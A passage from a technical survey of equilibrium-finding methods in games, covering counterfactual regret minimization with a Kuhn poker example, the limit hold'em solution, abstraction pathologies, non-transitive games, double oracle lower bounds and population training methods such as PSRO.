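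Seeing the opponent's moves removes this penalty but not the dependence on N. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current strategies have a gap of order √(N/t) in every round t, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better, because if all the opponent's moves have the same effect, the player has to find the best of N options from noisy samples, which takes on the order of N/ε² observations.

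The table gives the number of rounds after which the gap stays below ε, omitting constants and logarithms of 1/ε. The last two rows also omit logarithms of N.

| What each player observes | Best guarantee in these papers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all strategies | (ln N)/ε | 1/ε |
| Own payoff only | N/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁴ and N/ε² |
| Own payoff and the opponent's move | N/ε² | N/ε² |

The 1/ε bound, which *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) attributes to earlier work, applies to players who learn independently without knowing the payoff matrix. The N/ε² bound is more serious for large games. For N = 2^100 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^32 samples, and it applies to the average strategy as well as the last iterate. A learner that relies on sampled payoffs can do better only if the game has structure that lets it generalise from one message to another.

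### Why averaging is harder for networks

If a table stores the strategies, the player can keep a running average, so the cycles do no harm. But a neural network computes its strategy from its weights, and averaging the weights of several versions doesn't generally average their strategies.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a different strategy even when both networks play identically. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and plays heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). This probability is about 0.98 both when a = b = 2 and when a = b = −2, but averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network plays heads half the time. Large networks have many such symmetries, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output.

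Fiegel and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for the interest in last-iterate convergence. A method whose last iterate converges doesn't need to store past versions or train a second network to imitate the average. Rudolph and colleagues note that fictitious play, double oracle (which repeatedly adds best responses to a growing set of strategies) and counterfactual regret minimization all lack last-iterate convergence.

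However, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent covers strategies that the players can set exactly. In game trees, it requires updating the whole plan at once. Sokota and colleagues also ran a simpler version that updates each information set separately. It converged in their experiments, but they don't prove that it always does. They also give a version that pulls a neural network's parameters towards a reference point. The convergence proof would apply to that version only if each player's payoff were concave in their own parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

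## Counterfactual regret minimization in large game trees

Many games are large because players make many decisions in succession, and a player can learn each of these decisions separately. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) does this, and its average strategy provably approaches equilibrium. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) and tested it on poker. A player with a hundred two-way decisions has 2^100 pure strategies, but CFR needs only 200 running totals of regret for that player, one for each action at each information set.

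### One regret per information set

CFR compares actions by their counterfactual value. For an action a at an information set I, this is

v(I, a) = sum over histories h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) × (expected payoff if the player chooses a at h)

Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the choices that lead to h. It leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had steered towards I.

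After each iteration, CFR adds v(I, a) − v(I) to the running total R(I, a), where v(I) is the average of the counterfactual values under the current strategy. The total shows how much the player regrets not having always chosen a at I. A rule called regret matching then sets the next strategy:

σ(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / (sum over actions b of max(R(I, b), 0))

The player assigns probabilities to actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret, and assigns zero probability to the others. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

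Zinkevich and colleagues' decomposition theorem bounds a player's average regret over all pure strategies by the sum of local regrets, one for each information set. The local regret is the largest average regret of any action at that information set, or zero if that is negative. If every local regret goes to zero, so does the overall regret, and the average strategies approach equilibrium.

The proof works upwards from the end of the tree. At a player's last decision on a path, the player could have done better only by choosing a different action there, so the local regret accounts for all the regret from that point. One decision earlier, the best plan in hindsight can change the current action, the later ones, or both, and it gains at most the local regret plus the regrets already bounded at later decisions. Because players remember their own moves, the information sets that follow one action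 never overlap with those that follow another, so the sum counts each set only once.

### Two iterations in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds a queen and must check or bet. The opponent has a jack or a king, and each deal has probability 1/6. All strategies start uniform, and both players update at the same time.

| | Check, iteration 1 | Bet, iteration 1 | Check, iteration 2 | Bet, iteration 2 |
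|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against a jack | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff against a king | −1.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Counterfactual value | −1/12 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Regret | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Running total | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/8 |

The first entry, 0.75, is the first player's average payoff over the branches of the tree that follow a check with a queen against a jack. Half the time the opponent also checks, and the first player wins 1 chip. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player is equally likely to fold and lose 1 chip or call and win 2, for an average of 0.5.

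In the first iteration, the current strategy is worth 1/24, halfway between the counterfactual values of checking and betting. Only betting has positive regret, so the first player always bets with a queen in the second iteration. The same calculation at other information sets makes the opponent fold a jack and call with a king in that iteration. A bet now wins 1 chip from a jack and loses 2 to a king. Checking and then calling would break even, because the opponent now bets with every card after a check. The total regrets are now 1/24 for checking and 1/8 for betting, so the player checks with probability 1/4 in the third iteration. In equilibrium, the first player always checks with a queen.

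Although the first player never checked with a queen in the second iteration, CFR still updated the decision that follows a check and a bet, because counterfactual values don't depend on the player's own earlier choices. The average strategy does depend on them, because at each information set it weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own probability of getting there. In the first three iterations, the player checks a queen with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4, and calls the bet that follows with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The average strategy therefore calls with probability 2/3. CFR can keep these weighted sums in a table, so it doesn't need to store past strategies.

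### The bound and its pessimism

If payoffs span a range Δ and the player has A actions at an information set, regret matching keeps the average regret there below Δ√A/√T after T iterations. Adding this up over all M of a player's information sets gives

average regret ≤ Δ · M · √A / √T

If both players' regrets are at most ε, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most ε. Counterfactual regret minimization guarantees this after (ΔM√A/ε)² iterations, where Δ is the payoff range, M is the number of information sets per player and A is the number of actions. With Δ = 2, M = 1,000,000, A = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.6 × 10^17 iterations, each of which visits the whole tree. At one iteration per second, this would take about five billion years.

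The bound is so large partly because it assumes that the full range of payoffs is at stake at every information set in every iteration. Most information sets in poker are reached only after an unlikely deal, which limits their counterfactual regret. Zinkevich and colleagues show that in poker the bound depends on the number of betting sequences, not the number of card combinations. Their largest test game, a simplified version of Texas hold'em, has 57 million information sets but only 6,378 betting sequences after which a player must act. For this game, the sharper bound reduces the number of iterations needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 80 million.

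### Sampling part of the tree

Visiting the whole tree in every iteration wastes computation when many branches differ only in the cards. Zinkevich and colleagues instead dealt one set of cards per iteration and updated only the information sets consistent with those cards. Each iteration visited 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion game states. By their analysis, sampling raises the number of iterations needed in this game by a factor of about 10,000 but reduces the computation per iteration by a factor of almost 100 million.

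After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and its exploitability within the simplified game was below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After 2 billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, its exploitability was 2.2 thousandths. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. In tests on simplified games of different sizes, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound grows with the square of that number.

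Monte Carlo CFR extends sampling to the players' moves. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main forms. External sampling tries every action of one player and samples the moves of chance and the opponent. Outcome sampling follows a single path from start to finish. If each player makes ten two-way decisions, a full traversal reaches about a million endpoints, external sampling about a thousand, and outcome sampling one. Outcome sampling can also learn from games as they are played, without a simulator that can return to earlier positions.

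Outcome sampling divides each payoff by the probability of having sampled the moves that led to it, which keeps its estimates correct on average but makes them noisy. If the learner flips a coin to choose its move at each of ten decisions, a single payoff can be multiplied by as much as 2^10, and the learner needs many more samples to average out the error.

### CFR+, discounting and prediction

In ordinary CFR, an action that did badly early on can go unplayed for a long time, because the player does not try it again until its total rises above zero. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration. In the Kuhn example, it would have reset checking's total from −1/8 to zero after the first iteration. After the second, the totals would have been 1/6 for checking and 1/8 for betting, so the player would have checked with probability 4/7 instead of 1/4.

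CFR+ also weights iteration t by t in the average strategy, and the players take turns updating, so the second responds to the strategy the first has just computed. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) offer a partial explanation for CFR+'s success by proving a bound on tracking regret, which compares the player with a sequence of actions that may change over time instead of with one fixed action.

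Discounted CFR gradually shrinks old regrets. Before adding the regrets of iteration t, it multiplies each positive total by (t−1)^α / ((t−1)^α + 1) and each negative total by the same expression with β in place of α. Setting both exponents to 1 gives linear CFR, in which iteration t counts t times as much as the first. Over 1,000 iterations, the first 100 then carry about 1% of the weight instead of 10%, so the near-random play at the start distorts the totals less.

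Predictive CFR+ assumes that the latest regrets will recur and adds them once more before choosing the next strategy, much like the optimistic updates that reduce cycling in matrix games. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) reports that it is the fastest variant on most benchmarks. However, its exploitability can fall as slowly as T^(−1/2), even in a game with three strategies per player. The size of the regret totals acts as an inverse step size. In Predictive CFR+ these totals can shrink, so the steps get larger and the opponent's predictions get worse.

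Zhang and colleagues prevent this by never letting the overall size of the totals fall. They prove that the exploitability of the average strategy then falls as 1/T, provided the game has an equilibrium in which play reaches every decision point with positive probability. The bound contains constants that depend on the game, including the inverse of the smallest of those probabilities, which can be enormous in a deep tree. If an equilibrium player chooses evenly at each of 100 successive two-way decisions, the probability of reaching the last one is at most 2^-99, so the inverse is at least 2^99. No variant was best in all six of the small games Zhang and colleagues tested.

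It is also unclear why alternating updates help so much. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the typical speedup at one to two orders of magnitude and call it largely unexplained. They tested a common explanation, that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. They gave the second player the same new information either as a permanent addition to the regret totals, as in alternating updates, or as a forecast used once and then discarded. In a family of games with two strategies per player, the forecasting version ended with a duality gap 5 to 154 times as large, so prediction in this simple form can't account for the speedup.

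### Heads-up limit hold'em

The largest well-documented success of CFR is in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues first announced a solution in 2015 and describe it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). The game has 3.16 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Merging equivalent hands, such as those that differ only in how the suits are labeled, leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets.

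Storing the strategy and regrets at ordinary precision would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded and compressed the numbers to fit in 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 cores each. They divided the tree into 110,565 parts, which the computers updated in parallel with CFR+. Each iteration over the whole tree took 61 minutes. The run lasted 1,579 iterations and 68.5 days, and used about 900 core-years. For a game of this size, the general bound guarantees the same accuracy only after more than 10^35 iterations.

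The final strategy, called Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Bowling and colleagues had set a target of 1. Against a strategy below that target, someone who always played the best response, for 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, would still have at least a one-in-20 chance of not being ahead after 70 years. The calculation also shows that the game's value to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind. The width of this interval is the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability.

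The last iterate was kept as the final strategy. An average strategy was also computed for part of the run, but it was discarded because it was more exploitable. No theorem guaranteed that the last iterate would do well, so the evidence is a direct best-response calculation over the entire game, which was possible because the tree was small enough to traverse.

No larger game that people play competitively appears to have been solved to a comparably low measured exploitability since then. Later research has made CFR faster and extended it to bigger games by approximation. *GPU-CFR* (2026), for example, reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game for graphics processors. In a game tree with two choices at each decision, that speedup allows about six more decisions on each path in the same computing time.

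### Trees too large to visit

Even the fastest of these methods needs an entry for every information set. Suppose two debaters take turns sending ten messages of 100 bits each, and both see every message. There are 2^1000 possible histories, or about 10^301. After the first message alone, the second debater has 2^100 information sets, about 10^17 times as many as in all of limit hold'em.

Sampling doesn't solve this problem. A learner that played a million debates per second for a year would see about 3 × 10^13 of them. If the first debater's messages varied freely, the second debater would almost always face an information set that no earlier debate had reached. The table would have no regrets recorded there, so the second debater would respond at random.

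CFR also offers no advantage when a game has many actions but few decision points. If each player submits one 100-bit message without seeing the other's, each has a single information set with 2^100 actions, and CFR reduces to regret matching on the whole payoff matrix. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, its bound is 100 × 2^100 iterations, or about 10^32. Multiplicative weights, whose total regret over T iterations with N actions is at most 2√(T ln N), needs fewer than 28,000 iterations for the same guarantee. Both methods must still update 2^100 entries in each iteration.

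### Abstraction

When a tree is too large, researchers usually use abstraction, which means solving a smaller game and using its solution in the original. An abstraction can merge information sets, so that a player acts the same way in all of them, or remove some actions. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced limit hold'em to 57 million information sets by sorting hands of similar strength into ten groups in each betting round.

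In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested whether a finer abstraction, which is closer to the real game, gives a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. It has more than 10^86 pure strategies but only 288 information sets, so it is small enough to solve exactly. They restricted what each player could distinguish, solved the resulting game and measured how much the first player's strategy could lose in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In every restricted view below, a player learns only whether the shared card matches their own, not its rank.

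| First player's view | Opponent's view while solving | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell a jack from a queen at the deal | Can't tell a jack from a queen at the deal | 272 |
| Knows own card | Knows own card | 360 |
| Full game | Knows own card | 491 |
| Knows nothing about own card at the deal | Full game | 219 |
| Knows own card | Full game | 55 |

Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised the exploitability from 272 to 360. Giving only the first player complete information raised it further, to 491. Adding a betting option also raised exploitability, from 238 when players could only bet all their chips to 373 when they could also bet the size of the pot. An abstract game can have several equilibria, so Waugh and colleagues also looked for the least exploitable one in each of the card games. The one from the finer abstraction was still more exploitable,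 at 358 compared with 272.

They explain the problem with a small matrix game, where the entries are the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees about 5.3. If the abstraction leaves the column player only a and b, any probability of B from 5/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy. That range includes 8/9, and every strategy in it guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding column c makes the abstraction finer, but the row player's only equilibrium strategy is then to choose B with probability 6/11. In the full game, the column player can hold that strategy to 3.3 by playing d. This happens because the finer abstraction includes c, which lowers the row player's payoff for choosing B too often, but omits d, which lowers it for choosing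 B too rarely.

Giving the row player extra options can do even more harm. If the only strategies are B and c, the row player chooses B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. Once A is available, the row player switches to it because it earns 8 against c, but in the full game the column player can respond with d, against which A earns 0. The solver has learned to exploit the restricted opponent, and this doesn't help against an unrestricted one.

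Refinement is safe if the opponent has the full game. The solver then maximises the first player's worst case over all real replies, and giving that player more strategies cannot lower this maximum. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this. A player who doesn't know their own card at the deal, but prepares against an unrestricted opponent, is less exploitable than a fully informed player who prepares against any of the restricted opponents that Waugh and colleagues tried. In limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues report an exploitability of 106 thousandths of a big blind for a 2011 program that solved an abstract game in the usual way. A 2012 program used the same abstraction but searched for the strategy that was least exploitable in the real game, and its exploitability was 37. But solving a game with even one unrestricted player is rarely feasible, and with 100-bit messages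 it would again mean considering 2^100 replies.

Abstraction also depends on knowing which situations are alike. Two poker hands of similar strength usually call for similar play, so grouping them does little harm. In a game where a judge checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula, changing one bit can change the result, and a group of similar-looking assignments may contain only one that satisfies the formula and a billion that don't. Methods such as Deep CFR leave the grouping to a neural network, which estimates regrets for unvisited information sets.

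## Non-transitive games, double oracle and population training

When a game is too large to search in full, a learner can keep a small collection of complete strategies and add to it over time. The simplest version keeps only the latest strategy and trains the next one to beat it. This leads to steady progress if a strategy that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. In a non-transitive game, the new strategy may lose to an earlier one, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

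### Splitting a game into a rating and a cycle

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, study games where both players choose from the same strategies and the payoff φ(v, w) of v against w equals −φ(w, v). They call such a game transitive if every strategy has a rating f and the payoff is always the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

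"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" calls a game cyclic if every strategy's average payoff against all strategies is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors. It proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. A strategy's rating is its average payoff against all strategies, and subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves the cyclic part.

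Suppose A wins 95% of its games against B, B wins 65% against C, and C wins 65% against A. If the payoff is the share of wins minus the share of losses, the table is:

| | A | B | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Based on the ratings alone, A should beat B by 0.4 and C by 0.2, and C should beat B by 0.2. The actual results are 0.5 better than this for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A. The cyclic part is therefore rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 0.5.

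The equilibrium plays C with probability 0.6 and A and B with probability 0.2 each, so the highest-rated strategy isn't the one played most often. The ratings also depend on which strategies are in the table. With three copies of C instead of one, all ratings are zero, and with five, B has the highest rating.

The Elo system used in chess converts a rating difference into a probability of winning through an S-shaped curve. Self-play suits games that fit this model because the opponent improves along with the learner. A learner that trains against a much weaker opponent wins almost every game and learns little from the results. But *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that a game can have a consistent ranking without fitting Elo's curve. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives an example with three rock-paper-scissors players. The first always plays rock, the second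 chooses rock or scissors with equal probability, and the third always plays scissors. Counting draws as half a win, each scores 75% against the next. Elo's formula then predicts that the first scores 90% against the third, but the first actually scores 100%.

### Rising ratings without progress

A learner's rating can keep rising while its exploitability stays the same. Suppose three strategies form a cycle in which each wins 90% of its games against the next. A learner that always trains to beat its latest version goes round the cycle. If the developer rates each version only on its games against the previous one, every new version gains 382 Elo points. After three generations the learner is back at its first strategy with a rating 1,145 points higher. Its exploitability is 0.8 throughout, because one of the other two strategies wins 90% of games against it and loses 10%.

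Testing each version against all earlier ones would expose this cycle, but it can't reveal a weakness that no earlier version exploits. This can happen even in a game without cycles, such as one where each player names a 100-bit number and the larger number wins. A learner that raises its number slightly each time beats every earlier version, so its rating rises even when all versions play each other. Its exploitability remains 1 until it names the largest number.

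Developers can't be sure that a game has no cycles if they have seen only some of its strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that appears dominated may be part of a cycle that is only partly visible. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better.

### Spinning tops

Real games tend to have both transitive and cyclic parts, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the mix changes with skill in games that people enjoy playing. These games look like a spinning top if height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. Few strategies beat nearly everything or lose to nearly everything, while those of middling strength form many cycles.

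Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can contain extremely long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through their moves while either player can still win. Then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy is given a number, which its player encodes in their opening moves. Once both players have read each other's numbers, they look up who should win and play to produce that result. In Go, players can send about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board, and either can still resign afterwards. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, although no human would play them.

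To test the rest of the hypothesis, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly tree-search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. The games included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on very small boards. The researchers computed an equilibrium of each game's payoff table, grouped the agents it used into a top cluster, removed them and repeated. The clusters were largest at medium strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

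These samples are tiny and selective. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently. For the video game StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, and acknowledge that how those agents were trained affects the shape. Some games clearly don't fit. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play gets stronger, and Kuhn poker looks similar.

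The hypothesis affects how many strategies a learner should keep. Suppose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats the whole population. If the population contains an entire layer and nothing higher, the replacement must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from the same layer would have to beat itself. A population as large as the largest layer is therefore always enough. A learner that starts above that layer, for example by imitating skilled humans, can use a smaller population.

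In experiments on the sampled tables, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every game of skill. In a purely cyclic game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without searching the whole game tree.

Judged games may not have this shape, since their designers choose the rules to encode a question, not to make the game enjoyable. An S2P game has a narrow top for the player on the correct side, because one move beats every reply. But the number of layers matters as well as their width. In the number-naming game, each layer contains a single strategy, so a population of one is enough, but there are 2^100 layers to climb.

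### Double oracle

Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, lets the population grow instead of fixing its size. Each player starts with one or more strategies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, where players may use only the strategies in their populations.
2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture from among all strategies in the full game.
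3. Stop if neither best response improves on the restricted equilibrium. Otherwise, add the best responses to the populations.

Suppose double oracle starts rock-paper-scissors with only rock in both populations. The best response is paper, so both players add it. In the restricted game with rock and paper, both players choose paper, and the best response is scissors. Once they add scissors, the restricted equilibrium is the uniform mix. Neither player can gain by deviating from it, so the algorithm stops. In the same game, fictitious play still has a duality gap of 0.044 after 900 rounds.

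Double oracle ends at an exact equilibrium, because the best-response step has checked every strategy in the full game. It always stops, since each iteration before the last adds at least one new strategy and the game has finitely many. Linear programming solves the restricted game easily while the populations are small. In principle they can stay small, because the sampling theorem shows that a short list of strategies is enough for a good mixture. However, the √N lower bound for learning with best-response oracles means that double oracle can't always find such a mixture quickly.

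### Games that take exponentially many iterations

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that double oracle can take exponentially many iterations in games with very short descriptions. In the simplest such game, one player chooses a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. In the only equilibrium, both players choose among all 2^k strings with equal probability, so double oracle must add every string to reach it exactly, or about a million strings for k = 20.

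An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer iterations. When both populations contain the same t strings, the guesser is right with probability 1/t, so neither player can gain more than an amount proportional to 1/t. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε iterations, or on the order of 100 for ε = 0.01, regardless of k. This does not help if the hard question depends on the game's exact value.

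In their second game, double oracle takes exponentially many iterations even to approximate the equilibrium. Each player names a number from 0 to 2^k − 1, and the larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number allowed. If the largest number in the populations is M, both players name M in the restricted equilibrium. The only best response is M + 1, which earns 2, whereas any larger number earns 1, so each iteration raises the maximum by one. For k = 20, this takes about a million iterations starting from 0, and about 350,000 on average starting from random numbers. The duality gap stays at its maximum until the end, although each new strategy beats all the earlier ones.

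Zhang and Sandholm describe this game using a number of states proportional to k. The players choose their numbers one bit at a time, and the judge keeps track of whether the numbers are equal so far, might still differ by one, or differ by more. The players must not see this state, or they could base later bits on it. If the bonus for a margin of one is removed, the judge can end the game at the first difference, so players learn nothing useful from seeing the state. But then every number above M is a best response, and the lower bound holds only if the oracle always returns the smallest one.

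They also construct a game with a small tree. Chance picks one of k positions, and each player chooses 0 or 1. The first position is matching pennies. At every other position, the second player wins only if the first player chooses 0 and the second chooses 1. An equilibrium needs only two strategies per player, but with an unlucky start and tie-breaking, double oracle can fail to find one for 2^(k−1) iterations.

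| Game | Players see the state | Starting strategies | Tie-breaking | Iterations | Holds for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Yes | Any | Any | About 2^k | Of about 2^−k or less |
| Larger number, with bonus | No | Random | No ties | About 2^k | Below a constant |
| Larger number, no bonus | Yes | Random | Worst-case best responses | About 2^k | Below a constant |
| Tree with k positions | Yes | Worst case | Worst case throughout | At least 2^(k−1) | Below 2/k |

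The small-tree result is the most fragile because it depends on adding best responses that don't improve a player's payoff. A version of the algorithm that adds a strategy only if it improves the payoff by some minimum amount avoids the problem. This requirement doesn't help in the number-naming games, where every addition is a large improvement. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a small tree can cause exponential delays without worst-case tie-breaking.

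They also remark that double oracle tends to converge very fast in practice, needing only tens or hundreds of iterations for strong play even in games too large to enumerate, such as StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because strong play can still be exploitable. The bounds also depend on exact best responses. In the number-naming game with k = 20, an imprecise oracle that returned a random number above M would typically reach the top in fewer than 20 iterations.

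### Double oracle in game trees

Ordinary double oracle mixes complete plans, which is wasteful in a game tree. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game where the first player chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables and both then play at that table. A plan for the second player specifies a move for each table, so there are nine plans. In 122 of 150 trials, double oracle added all nine. With 20 tables there would be about 3.5 billion plans, although the second player would still choose just one of three moves in each game.

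Their extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets players mix separately at each information set. A move is available at an information set in the restricted game if any strategy in the population makes it there. Counterfactual regret minimization solves the restricted game, and the algorithm then adds best responses as before. Each iteration except the last adds at least one move, so the number of iterations is at most the number of information sets, including endpoints. In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than ordinary double oracle was after 150.

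A small number of iterations doesn't guarantee a short running time. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO halves the permitted error in the restricted game each time it looks for new best responses. Counterfactual regret minimization needs about four times as many iterations to halve the error, so 20 halvings multiply that number by about 10^12. In the worst case, the total computation is exponential in the number of information sets. Tang and colleagues instead compute best responses at regular intervals, which makes the total polynomial. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) adds sampling to reduce the computation further.

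These guarantees are polynomial in the size of the tree, which can be exponential in the length of the rules. In the number-naming game, a player who remembers their own earlier bits has 2^k − 1 information sets, so XDO's bound is no better than 2^k iterations.

### Policy-space response oracles and leagues

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend double oracle to neural networks. Each strategy in the population is a network, and the networks play one another to estimate a payoff table. A meta-strategy solver uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents, and reinforcement learning trains a new network against that mixture. If the solver always chooses the latest network, PSRO becomes self-play. A uniform mixture makes it a form of fictitious play, and an equilibrium mixture makes it double oracle with approximate best responses.

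AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method called league training. Its main agents trained against a large league of current and past agents. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents learned to defend against these exploiters. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as covering more of the cycles at the league's current level. The league could correct only the weaknesses that its exploiters found, so AlphaStar's success against humans doesn't bound its exploitability.

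*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any solver that uses only the payoffs among known strategies, there is an N-by-N game where PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy, even with exact best responses. The equilibrium may be a single strategy that a solver with knowledge of the full game could reach in three iterations. Each of these games is constructed for one particular solver, so the theorem doesn't show that such failures are common.

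Their own method trains several candidates against different mixtures. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture of the enlarged population would be, then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate. In a test on a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the best mixture had an estimated exploitability of 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with an equilibrium solver and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These estimates come from trained opponents, so they are less reliable than exact calculations.

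*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) addresses how much a player should use a newly added strategy. An earlier method, online double oracle, runs multiplicative weights on the population and resets all weights to be equal after each addition. Virtual double oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start. Because payoffs are linear, computing this weight takes only one evaluation of the new strategy against the opponent's average strategy. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's weight is 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

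If newly added strategies don't take too large a share of play when they are added, the duality gap within the population falls as √(k/T), where k is the final population size and T is the number of rounds. This bound doesn't cover strategies outside the population. In the number-naming game, the gap within the population could be almost zero while the gap in the full game was still at its maximum. The reconstructed weights can also do harm when best responses are inaccurate. In tests of this case on Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel, the method produced more exploitable strategies than resetting the weights did, unless the researchers reduced the influence of past results.

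*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate strategies as programs, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to search for new learning algorithms.

None of these methods has a reliable stopping rule if the best responses are approximate. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that developers commonly stop double oracle when the value of the restricted game barely changes between iterations. In the number-naming game with both players starting at 0, that value is 0 at every iteration, so this rule would stop the algorithm almost immediately, while the duality gap is still at its maximum. Stopping when training finds no better response is also unreliable. If only one message in 2^100 beats the current population, reinforcement learning will almost certainly miss it, and the algorithm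 will stop before reaching equilibrium.

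## Where error enters when neural networks replace tables

The convergence theorems for self-play assume that a player can adopt whatever strategy the learning rule prescribes. A trained network can fail to do this for four reasons. The network may be too small to play any equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium may require a mixture of networks even though the developer trains only one per player. Gradient training may not find the best parameters, and the network may play badly in positions that rarely came up in training.

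### Equilibrium among networks

Suppose the first player in a zero-sum game is a network that reads a logical formula, submits an assignment and wins 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. Suppose also that the formula is satisfiable, but no network of the chosen size finds a satisfying assignment. The first player then scores 0 with every available network, so every pair of networks is an exact equilibrium of the game restricted to networks of that size. The payoff wrongly indicates that the formula is unsatisfiable. In the full game, the first player could gain 1 by submitting a satisfying assignment, so the duality gap is 1. Training a new network of the same size to exploit the pair would not reveal this gap, because that network couldn't find a satisfying assignment either.

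### Mixtures of networks and single networks

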